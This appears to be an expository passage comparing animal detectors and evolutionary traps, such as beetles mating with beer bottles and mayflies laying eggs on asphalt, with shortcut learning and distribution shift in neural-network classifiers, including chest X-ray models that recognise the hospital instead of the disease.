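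| Poisonous caterpillars in 100 | Eat all | Eat none | Inspect all, eat the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 0 | 79 |
| 5 | 45 | 0 | 75 |
| 10 | −10 | 0 | 70 |

When only one caterpillar in 100 is poisonous, the bird does best to eat them all and accept an occasional poisoning, because inspection uses 20 units of energy and saves only 10. A more selective bird would have less energy, though a biologist who saw this one eat a poisonous caterpillar might think its detector needed improving. Inspection becomes worthwhile when more than 2% are poisonous. If the bird can't inspect caterpillars, it should stop eating them when more than one in 11, or about 9%, are poisonous.

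Lynn used the theory to explain a puzzle about warning colours, which many unpalatable insects have. In three experiments with birds and artificial prey, the number of attacks on unpalatable prey rose when such prey were more common. Biologists had assumed that a bird must attack a fixed number of them, perhaps ten, before it learns to avoid them, in which case the number of attacks shouldn't rise.

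In Lynn's model, a bird meets 200 prey. A good one is worth 1 unit, a bad one costs 1 unit, and the two kinds overlap in a way that represents a learner's uncertainty about which to attack. The bird may see the difference perfectly well and still not know what it means. With the average good and bad prey two standard deviations apart, the best threshold gives these results:

| Bad prey among 200 | Chance that the bird attacks each bad one | Bad prey attacked | Share of good prey attacked |
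|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 7 | 99% |
| 50 | 33% | 16 | 94% |
| 100 | 16% | 16 | 84% |
| 150 | 6% | 9 | 67% |

A bird that rarely meets bad prey does best to attack freely, so each bad one is at high risk of attack, but total attacks on them are low because there are so few. As bad prey become more common, the model predicts that the number of attacks on them rises and then falls as the bird becomes cautious. The three experiments fit the predicted rise but did not show the later fall. The fall would be stronger evidence for the model, because the rise would also be expected if birds simply ate more of what they met.

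The rule also assumes that each encounter is isolated. Holen and Sherratt (2020) review models in which an animal meets things repeatedly, and find that a higher chance of an undesirable outcome can make it accept more of them, not fewer. This happens only if the outcome is worse than the alternatives but not harmful in itself. A bird that spends a minute on a nearly worthless beetle loses only what it could have found in that minute. When such beetles are everywhere, there is less to find, so the bird loses less by accepting one and can be less selective.

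### Look-alikes that evolve

Many look-alikes in nature evolved their resemblance because it fools detectors, whereas cat litter is radioactive for reasons unrelated to the detectors at ports. Hoverflies are harmless, but birds that avoid wasps also avoid hoverflies because both have black and yellow stripes. This is Batesian mimicry, in which an undefended species resembles a defended one. In Müllerian mimicry, several defended species resemble each other, so a predator that has learned to avoid one avoids the rest.

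A bird that avoids striped insects has a wasp detector, and passing up a hoverfly is a false alarm. Suppose a sting harms the bird 10 times as much as eating a hoverfly benefits it. The bird should then avoid striped insects if more than one in 11 is a wasp, which means fewer than 10 hoverflies for every wasp. If the bird lost less by passing up a hoverfly, it should keep avoiding striped insects even with more hoverflies per wasp.

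But mimics also change the conditions their protection depends on. If hoverflies multiply past that limit, striped insects become worth attacking, and the stripes no longer protect either hoverflies or wasps. Here the share of look-alikes depends partly on how the detector responds, whereas in the smoke alarm and border monitor examples it was fixed by the location. However, in Holen and Sherratt's models, some classic predictions about Batesian mimicry can reverse when the imitated species is unprofitable but not harmful.

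Mimicry can also work by attraction. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest makes begging calls that resemble those of a whole brood, and the foster parents bring food as they would for a brood. Like the banded rod, the cuckoo's call is a supernormal stimulus, but it was favoured by selection rather than made by an experimenter.

Humans can easily tell many mimics from the species they imitate. Kikuchi, Dornhaus and colleagues (2019), in *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity*, tested one explanation for why predators may not, using undergraduates who hunted prey on a screen. Each of the 36 prey had a colour and a shape. One trait perfectly predicted whether the prey was good or bad, while the other had only two values and was right 78% of the time. Students lost twice as much by attacking a bad prey as they gained by attacking a good one.

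The imperfect trait was still worth using, because a student who attacked all 18 prey with its favourable value would hit 14 good ones and 4 bad ones, for a net gain of 6 units. A student who had learned the perfect trait could gain 18. When the perfect trait had only two values, students relied on it almost exclusively. They relied on it less when it had four values, and when it had eight they relied more on the imperfect trait.

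In a varied community, a mimic may need to share only the one feature that predators learn. The students went back to the reliable trait when one good kind and one bad kind among the eight were much more common than the rest. They mostly attacked the common good kind and left the others alone. These results don't show whether birds make the same compromise, because the students learned each set of prey in one short game and risked only points.

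### Beetles on beer bottles

Natural selection adjusted these detectors to conditions that lasted for many generations. When people change an animal's surroundings quickly, its threshold may no longer suit the new conditions. An animal is in an evolutionary trap when, because of a recent change, a response that used to serve it well leads it to choose something harmful over a better available option. Biologists call this an ecological trap when the choice is about where to live or breed.

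In a well-known example, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz found male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles that drivers had thrown from their cars along a road near Dongara, Western Australia (*Beetles on the Bottle*, 1983). They identified the beetles as *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, but entomologists later assigned them to a close relative, *J. saundersii*. In WGBH's retelling, *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), three of the first four bottles they found had males on them. The two biologists then set out four bottles on open ground, and two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour. In total, six males mounted the bottles, and each stayed until the biologists removed it.

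Female jewel beetles are golden brown, larger than the males, and covered in small dimples. The beer bottles were large and a similar brown, with rows of small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males responded to the colour and to the way the bumps reflected light. The beer can't have attracted them, because the bottles were dry and the males did not gather at the neck. A wine bottle of a different brown attracted none, but it also differed in shape from the squat beer bottles, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of colour.

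In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Gwynne said a male might respond so readily because sperm takes little effort to produce. An occasional mating error therefore does him little harm, whereas reproduction demands far more of a female. In the rule, *C* is small for him and a missed female is a large loss, so his threshold should be low. But that reasoning assumes the mistake ends soon, and a male that stays on a bottle in the sun until something removes him loses much more. Ants attacked one male while he was still trying to mate, and Rentz recalled seeing pieces of many beetles on the ground beside the more attractive bottles.

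WGBH adds that brewers learned of the harm and switched to smooth glass, after which the beetles lost interest. It gives no source for this, and we can't infer from six males on four bottles whether the population declined. Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto proposed in 2006 that researchers should call a habitat a trap only after showing that animals like it at least as much as an alternative and that those choosing it survive or reproduce less well. Indigo buntings meet both conditions in some American forests. They prefer to nest along the abrupt edges that people make, where predators also concentrate and the buntings' nests do worst. The beetles chose bottles, and some died there, but nobody compared the bottles with real females nearby or counted the offspring.

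### Mayflies on roads and solar panels

Mayflies live in water as larvae, and the adults have to find water again to lay their eggs. Daylight contains waves that vibrate in many directions, but light that glances off a smooth water surface vibrates mostly horizontally. Mayflies find water by detecting this polarised light. Until recently, little else in their surroundings reflected light this way over a large area.

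Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?*, report that asphalt roads attract swarming and egg-laying mayflies because the asphalt reflects polarised light as water does. At sunset near mountain streams, several species swarmed and mated above dry roads and shiny black plastic sheets, and the females laid their eggs on the asphalt instead of in the stream. Earlier observers had supposed that the insects used roads only as landmarks for their swarms, but that would not explain why they laid eggs there. Some artificial surfaces polarise light more strongly than water and attract more insects, so they act as supernormal stimuli.

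*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* cites a count of 1.5 million mayflies in one night on an illuminated road, where the egg-laying adults formed a layer about a centimetre thick beneath the lamps. We can't tell from that count how many came because of polarised light, since the lamps also attracted them. The same two causes operate at a bridge over the Danube, where researchers watched mass swarms in the summers of 2012 and 2013. Females fly upstream to lay their eggs, following the polarised reflection from the river. The bridge interrupts that reflection, the lamps attract them, and they lay their eggs on the road.

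Solar panels are also smooth and dark. An anti-reflective coating may not solve the problem for every species, because a look-alike for one may not be a look-alike for another. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports that a commercial anti-reflective glass with microscopic pores made panels less polarising for horseflies but drastically more attractive to certain mayflies than smooth glass did, probably because the coated panels looked like calm water, which these mayflies prefer. In field experiments, covers with the surface texture of rose petals strongly reduced the attraction for both horseflies and the mayfly *Ephemera danica*.

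### What a controlled dummy adds to a field count

The solar panel experiments worked much like Ewert's experiments with strips. The researchers changed the surface of otherwise similar panels and compared how many insects each attracted. When the panels lie in the same field on the same evening, the weather and the size of the swarm can't explain a difference in the number of mayflies. Comparing a road with a river doesn't isolate the effect of reflected light in this way, because the two also differ in temperature, smell, sound and height.

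The bottles share their colour, size, shine and bumps with a female beetle, and because every bottle has all of these features, it is hard to tell which ones attract males. To separate colour from bumps, an experimenter could set out equal numbers of brown bumpy bottles, brown smooth ones, clear bumpy ones and clear smooth ones. If only the brown bumpy bottles attracted males, both features would be necessary. If both kinds of brown bottle attracted males equally well, the bumps would not matter. The experimenter should also rotate the bottles among the same positions and show each kind equally often, to avoid the problem Tinbergen discovered too late.

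We also can't calculate a false-alarm rate from finding six males on bottles at the roadside, because we don't know how many others flew past. Nor do we know whether the males would have chosen a bottle over a real female, because Gwynne and Rentz did not offer them both.

An experimenter using dummies can test only the features he or she thinks of. Juvenile fish on a coral reef rarely choose to settle on dead coral, so a test that offered them live and dead pieces would suggest that they are not at risk of doing so. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* reports that on a real reef they did settle on dead coral when adults of their species were there. The adults' presence had presumably been a good sign while the coral was healthy. Only field observation can show how often this happens, or how many bottles lie along a beetle's flight path.

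### Which animals get out of a trap

An animal can learn to escape a trap only if it survives its mistake and gets some sign that it made one. An adult mayfly lives for a few days at most, and in some species for only hours. She dies after laying her eggs and never finds out whether they survive. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* attributes such failures to learn to several barriers, including how cues are spread over space and time, the disadvantages of learning, and limits on which associations an animal can form.

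A long life doesn't remove these barriers. Lake sturgeon can live for decades, and they start spawning in response to water temperature and the phase of the moon. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* suggests that climate change could make these cues unreliable and turn them into a trap. In its experiments with predators, larval survival depended on how many larvae drifted together, how bright the night was, and the temperature at which the eggs had developed. The adults leave the eggs where they spawn, so a female that spawns on a bad night gets no feedback that could change what she does next year.

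*Can Fish Escape the Evolutionary Trap Induced by Microplastics?* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how young goldfish, largemouth bass and bighead carp respond to plastic particles that resemble their food. In a maze, 20 fish of each species could swim towards brown particles, which matched the colour of their food, or towards particles of other colours. Eleven of the bass and seven of the goldfish went to the brown particles first. The bass's first choices are weak evidence of a preference, but they also stayed near the brown particles longer, and that difference was statistically significant. Carp spent longer near particles that smelled of food.

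The species also differed in what happened after a fish took in a pellet. Bass quickly spat pellets out. Goldfish held them for longer, and X-rays showed pellets near the grinding teeth in the throats of six out of 10 goldfish. In another test, one goldfish out of six kept a pellet until filming ended. Carp filter their food from the water, and all of the carp had plastic fragments beside their gills. Bass therefore seem best able to avoid swallowing plastic, because they can reject a pellet in the mouth after mistaking it for food by sight, though each rejection still takes time and energy. Liang and colleagues tested each fish only once per condition so that learning wouldn't affect the results, so we don't know whether bass would stop approaching brown plastic after repeated encounters.

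Learning may also slow the evolution of a better detector. Seed beetles lay their eggs on seeds, and their larvae do badly in seeds that are already infested. *The reliability of environmental cues shape learning and selection against deleterious alleles* reports experiments in which inbred females took longer than others to find uninfested seeds but had caught up by the last run. They caught up most when they had a reliable cue to learn from. Natural selection can act on a genetic difference only if it affects survival or reproduction, and here learning had reduced the difference in how quickly females found good seeds. If the same happened in a trap, the animals that learned would be better off, but their descendants would inherit much the same tendency to approach the look-alike.

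*Eco-evolutionary feedbacks under artificial light at night* finds only limited evidence of evolution in response to such light, although it has killed insects for more than a century, which seems long enough for selection to have had an effect. One explanation is that an inherited change and a direct effect of the surroundings can cancel each other out. For example, city moths might inherit a weaker attraction to lamps while something about city life strengthens it. A biologist who counted moths at lamps in the city and the countryside would then see no difference.

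Rearing animals from both places in the same conditions removes that problem. Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert did this in 2016 with small ermine moths from 10 populations, some from brightly lit towns and others from places with dark skies. They collected the moths as young larvae, raised them together, and tested the adults with a lamp. Moths from the towns flew to it less often, which points to an inherited change, since none of them had flown around a street lamp before. Altermatt and Ebert expected the change to have drawbacks, because a moth that flies less may find less food and fewer new places to live.

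## Shortcuts in trained classifiers

An image classifier acquires its responses from labelled examples in hours or days, whereas ermine moths from brightly lit towns probably came to respond less to lamps over many generations. The classifier is usually a neural network, a calculation that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an image's pixels into a score for each possible label. Engineers start with random weights. They run some labelled images through the network, measure its average error, and change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error, then repeat these three steps thousands of times. This procedure is called gradient descent.

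The average error depends only on the network's answers, not on how it reached them. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A rule that detects grass and a rule that detects cows then give the same answer for every photograph, so they have the same average error. The examples therefore don't favour the rule the engineers wanted, and the one the network learns depends on other things, such as its structure and starting weights.

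### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules by which images they work on. Some rules fail even on the training images. Others overfit, meaning they work on the training images but fail on new images from the same distribution. A shortcut works on both the training images and new images from that distribution, but fails on images that differ systematically from them, where the intended rule would still work.

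"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when stars and moons could appear anywhere. It had learned to use position, whereas a person would have used shape. The moons were also smaller than the stars, so counting white pixels would have worked too. The table shows how often each rule would be right if half the pictures are stars.

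| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same arrangement | Any position | Any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Memorise the training pictures, otherwise guess | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Position | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Number of white pixels | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| Shape | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Moving the shapes in test images exposes a classifier that tells stars from moons by their position, but not one that tells them apart by counting pixels. A test exposes a shortcut only if it varies that shortcut's cue independently of the target, so engineers who test for one shortcut can easily miss another.

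The network in this example has a separate weight for every pixel, so it can easily use position. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. They also describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, although rats have barely any colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for smell.

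### Simple cues crowd out complex ones

Classifiers tend to learn simple rules during training. Researchers call this simplicity bias and have often credited it with preventing overfitting. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether it can go too far. They measured a cue's simplicity by how many thresholds a classifier needs in order to use it. For example, a classifier needs one threshold if every value above zero means "yes", but four if "yes" and "no" alternate across five bands of values.

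In one artificial dataset, each example was a list of 50 cues, any one of which was enough to classify every example correctly. One simple cue required a single threshold, and the other 49 required four each. Scrambling the simple cue after training reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 complex cues had no effect. Networks trained without the simple cue reached 100% accuracy, so the complex cues were not too hard to learn.

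A small calculation suggests why a network can come to rely on the simpler of two cues. Suppose cue *A* is 1 for every "yes" and −1 for every "no". Cue *B* is 0 for every "yes", and for "no" it is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. At first the network adds the two cues, each multiplied by its weight, and a high total means "yes". Raising *A*'s weight improves the total for every example. Raising *B*'s weight improves it for the "no" examples where *B* is −1, worsens it equally where *B* is 1, and changes nothing for "yes". Gradient descent therefore starts by raising *A*'s weight alone. By the time the network could develop the two thresholds that *B* requires, *A* has removed most of the error, and little remains to push the weights towards *B*. Shah and colleagues proved a result of this kind for networks with a single layer between input and output.

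Four networks showed the same pattern when trained on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, pairing a zero with a car or a one with a truck. All four reached 100% accuracy by using the digit and ignoring the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when trained on that task alone.

Networks can still rely on a simple cue when complex cues are more accurate. In another dataset, the simple cue could give at most 95% accuracy, while every complex cue could give 100%. Six networks did not use the complex cues and scored between 94% and 95% on new data, so simplicity bias lowered their accuracy even under the conditions they were trained for.

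The bias is unusually easy to see in these datasets. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a "feature". Cues in ordinary photographs aren't cleanly separated, so it is harder to tell whether a network has ignored one completely.

### Texture or shape

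In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images that combined one object's shape with the conflicting texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They tested people, who saw each image for 0.3 seconds, and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both the people and the networks had to choose from the same 16 categories.

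Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the four networks chose it between 17.2% (VGG-16) and 42.9% (AlexNet) of the time. This difference is too large to be explained by the excluded answers or by the many images that were hard to recognise. All four networks had also correctly classified the original objects and textures.

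The preference for texture depended on the training images. When the researchers replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with that of a random painting, a ResNet-50 network trained on the results chose shape over texture 81% of the time, up from 22%. Texture had been enough for much of the original task. A network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes, had the right label among its first five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

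### Equal on the test, different in use

The simplicity of cues doesn't always determine which one a classifier learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data like the training data. These models may behave very differently from each other on other kinds of data.

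Their simplest illustration is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate of *β* per day and stays infectious for *D* days on average. At first, infections grow exponentially at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, so only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. In an invented example, *β* = 0.4 with *D* = 5 and *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected under the first pair and about 30% under the second. Someone who fits the model to the first few weeks could get either forecast, depending on where the fitting procedure starts.

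D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, so one copy might score 15% and another 24%. A copy's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on pixelated ones.

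Ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease also varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera not used in training. That test set was smaller, which adds random variation, but a statistical test suggested that size alone didn't explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy varied more than expected for one of the four skin types tested (*p* = 0.03), but with four tests, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

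The networks that Shah and colleagues trained all relied on the same cue, while these copies differed in the cue they used. This may be because Shah and colleagues made one cue much simpler than the rest. Photographs may contain several cues that are about equally easy to learn, in which case the random seed can determine which one a network uses.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the data favour the wrong cue. In one such case, a network relied heavily on the ink marks that dermatologists draw around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. The marks reflect the doctor's judgement, so the most accurate rule for those images must use them, and training more copies of the network will not help. When the training procedure is underspecified, some copies may already be good enough, and a test that separates the cues could identify them.

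### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Labels drawn from radiologists' reports marked 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% at Indiana University's network.

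The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both mixed | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

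The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, but within each hospital it did no better than the model trained only on that hospital. Its advantage came from ranking X-rays from one hospital against X-rays from the other. About nine in ten of the test set's X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about one in five of those without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the images, scores 0.861.

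A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and from Mount Sinai. A heat map of the regions that influenced the network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

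To test whether the network used its ability to recognise the hospital when predicting pneumonia, the researchers varied how informative the hospital was. They assembled groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.899 on new X-rays from those two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The rise at the original hospitals is strong evidence that the model used the hospital as a cue. The fall at Indiana is less certain, because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

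The model trained on data from both hospitals also had the highest AUC at Indiana in the first experiment, so pooling data may have helped it elsewhere even while inflating its score at the hospitals it trained on. The researchers found no significant drop in two of the five comparisons between training hospitals and outside hospitals.

Training and using a model at one hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell every time whether a portable X-ray came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two places used machines from different manufacturers, and the image archive stored the emergency department's X-rays with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images.

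### COVID-19 and the letter in the corner

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their positive and negative images came from different sources, so a network could tell them apart by any systematic difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) trained models in the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The models did well on new images from those sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, even though all the Spanish images came from one region.

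The researchers used heat maps to look for the cues. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows on the image, the image edges and the outline of the heart. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. It changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed markers and altered the borders.

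Finally, they edited the images by hand, much as Tinbergen changed one feature of a dummy at a time. Giving an X-ray the marker style of the positive images raised the model's estimated odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Both swaps changed the estimate more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the estimate. I find the edits more convincing than the heat maps because the edits show that changing a medically irrelevant detail changes the model's answer.

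The networks' complexity did not explain the poor results in Spain, because simpler models had the same trouble. Some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs in their lungs, but counting only the X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease did not eliminate the gap in performance.

A model can do well on images from a second hospital without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both the original and the external images. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both sets, a model could use sex as a cue and still pass the external test.

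A drop in accuracy does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from the same institution and found AUCs of 0.76 and 0.67. The second set ran almost a year later than the first, so the patients or the disease may have changed. Without a test of the suspected cue, such as editing it in the images, the drop can't be attributed to a shortcut.

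### Remedies and what they require

The most direct remedy is to balance the examples so that the unwanted cue no longer predicts the label. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cows stand on grass and 900 of 1,000 camels stand on sand. Looking for grass gives the right answer 90% of the time. If engineers keep only 100 photographs of each combination of animal and ground, looking for grass is right half the time, but they lose 1,600 of their 2,000 photographs. They must also know about the cue and have examples of every combination. DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset contained no positive X-rays from the NIH, so no subset of it could have balanced disease against source. Even a balanced dataset may not be enough. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model can still do worse on one group because that group's examples are more complex for it to learn.

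Balancing can need far fewer examples if engineers retrain only the network's last layer, which combines the features that earlier layers have computed. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson found that networks that relied on backgrounds had often learned the intended features too. Retraining the last layer on a small balanced set matched more elaborate methods on standard tests. This works only if the earlier layers have learned useful features. In the proof by Shah and colleagues, the weights for the complex cue hardly moved from their random starting values, so a new last layer would receive little useful information about that cue.

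Engineers can also remove the cue from the training images, as Geirhos and colleagues did with texture. But texture helps identify objects in ordinary photographs. The ResNet-50 trained only on repainted images identified 60.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the one trained on ordinary photographs. Training on both kinds of image and then briefly on ordinary ones again avoided this loss, raising accuracy to 76.7%.

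A cue is harder to remove when it is spread throughout the image. Some researchers remove everything except the lungs from X-rays before looking for COVID-19. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* (Bassi and Attux) reports that, with this method, heat maps matched areas that radiologists consider important, but signs of dataset bias remained. This fits the finding that most regions of an X-ray can reveal the hospital. Similarly, deleting applicants' names could not fix an Amazon hiring tool that preferred men, because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

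Another approach is to give the network a better shortcut. Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, make a rough guess from the part of the input that ought to matter, such as the animal cut out from its background, and supply that guess to the main network along with the full image. In a simple test, a network had to learn a curve containing the term *x*⁵ from values of *x* between 0 and 1, where a curve with *x*⁴ looks almost the same. Between 1 and 2, the network's typical error was 18.1 without a hint and 0.2 with *x*⁵ as an extra input. With *x*⁴ instead, the error was 9.1 because the network followed the wrong curve. The error on the training range was about the same in every case, so it would not have revealed the bad hint.

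When Shah and colleagues trained several networks and combined their predictions, the combination still used none of the complex cues, presumably because each network had the same bias.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger one, first trained on about 300 million images. Its accuracy on the pixelated images averaged 55.5%, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. But the accuracy of copies trained with different seeds still varied about eight times as much on those images as on ordinary ones, so the cues the larger network used still depended on the seed.

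Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, learn from far more varied material but can still rely on features that usually occur together. In 2025, An Vo and colleagues gave leading models altered pictures of familiar things, such as an animal with an extra leg or an Adidas-style logo with a fourth stripe, and asked them to count the altered features. Only about 17% of the answers were right on average, and most of the wrong ones gave the usual number. Almost every Adidas logo online has three stripes, so a model can usually get the number right by recognising the logo instead of counting. The several generations of models released since then may do better on these pictures.

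### Is a shortcut a legitimate predictor?

One could argue that a classifier such as the pneumonia model should use any cue that improves its predictions. The hospital does predict the disease, and doctors also take into account how common an illness is among their patients.

Relying on shortcuts is reasonable when a model is used in the conditions it was trained in. A skin cancer model that didn't use ink marks would make more mistakes on its training images. But a model's single score for an X-ray mixes evidence in the image with an assumption about the hospital, and a doctor at another hospital can't separate them.

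Suppose an X-ray has features that are four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. At a hospital where 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a 4% chance of pneumonia. But if that hospital's images look like Mount Sinai's, the model may start from Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2% and report 68%. A better model would evaluate the X-ray alone and let each hospital enter its own rate. The rate would still improve the prediction, and the hospital could update it when it changed.

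Some cues work in every hospital but are still unhelpful. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to detect the tube. Such a model might score well everywhere, because all hospitals use chest tubes, but miss newly arrived emergency patients who don't have one yet.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in their 2020 paper that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on what the model is used for, just as whether the shark made a mistake depended on what we took its target to be. A researcher counting treated patients in an archive could reasonably use a model that looks for tubes, but a doctor deciding whom to treat could not.

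## When the conditions of use differ from the training data

When a detector trained on an archive of treated patients is used in an emergency department, the patients there differ from those in the archive. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, which means any difference between the inputs a detector receives in use and its training distribution, the probability distribution its training examples came from. Some shifts are much easier to correct than others.

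### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be an input, such as a camera image, and *y* its correct label, such as "gun" or "no gun". The distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each combination, and we can split it in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* | *y*),

where *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the label given the input.

In covariate shift, *P*(*x*) changes and *P*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Suppose engineers train a gun detector on images from schools without a band and install it in a school that has one. Clarinets now appear in many more images, but a clarinet still isn't a gun, so the ideal rule stays the same. A detector that responds to any dark tube in someone's hand would be almost as good as the ideal rule in the first schools but much worse in the new one. Something similar may have happened with ZeroEyes, a commercial gun detector.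 According to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, ZeroEyes sent a school into lockdown over a pupil's clarinet, though we don't know what its training images contained.

In label shift, *P*(*y*) changes and *P*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Engineers often train a detector on a much higher proportion of targets than it will meet in use, because it can't learn from a handful of examples. Suppose half of the training images show a gun, but only one image in 100,000 does in use. Guns look the same as in training, and phones and clarinets make up the same share of the images without guns. Suppose also that the detector correctly gives an image a 90% chance of showing a gun under training conditions, which is odds of 9 to 1. In use, the odds before seeing the image are 1 to 99,999 instead of 1 to 1, so the same image has odds of 9 to 99,999, or a chance of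 about 1 in 11,000.

In concept shift, *P*(*y* | *x*) changes. Suppose a drama club starts carrying replica pistols that look exactly like real ones on camera. An image that nearly always meant a gun now usually means a prop, and no amount of training on such images can teach a detector to tell the two apart. Mayflies face the same problem, because strongly polarised light used to mean water and may now mean asphalt.

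The same event can cause different kinds of shift for different detectors. If a camera is sharp enough to show the orange tip on a replica gun, replicas and real guns look different in its images, so the drama club's replicas cause only a covariate shift. More cat litter passing through a port causes a concept shift for a monitor that only counts gamma rays, but a covariate shift for one that sorts them by energy well enough to tell clay from plutonium.

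A detector in use often faces all three kinds of shift at once. Label shift is the easiest to correct, since an engineer who knows how common the target is can rescale the odds as above. For covariate shift, engineers can weight each training example by *P*new(*x*)/*P*old(*x*), which is how common such an input is in use divided by how common it was in training. If clarinets appear in 0.1% of the training images and 5% of those in use, each clarinet image gets a weight of 50. This method needs unlabelled images from the new school but no new labels. It fails if the training set has no clarinets, because there are no examples to reweight. Concept shift requires new labels or, if the inputs are identical, a different sensor.

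### What a held-out score leaves open

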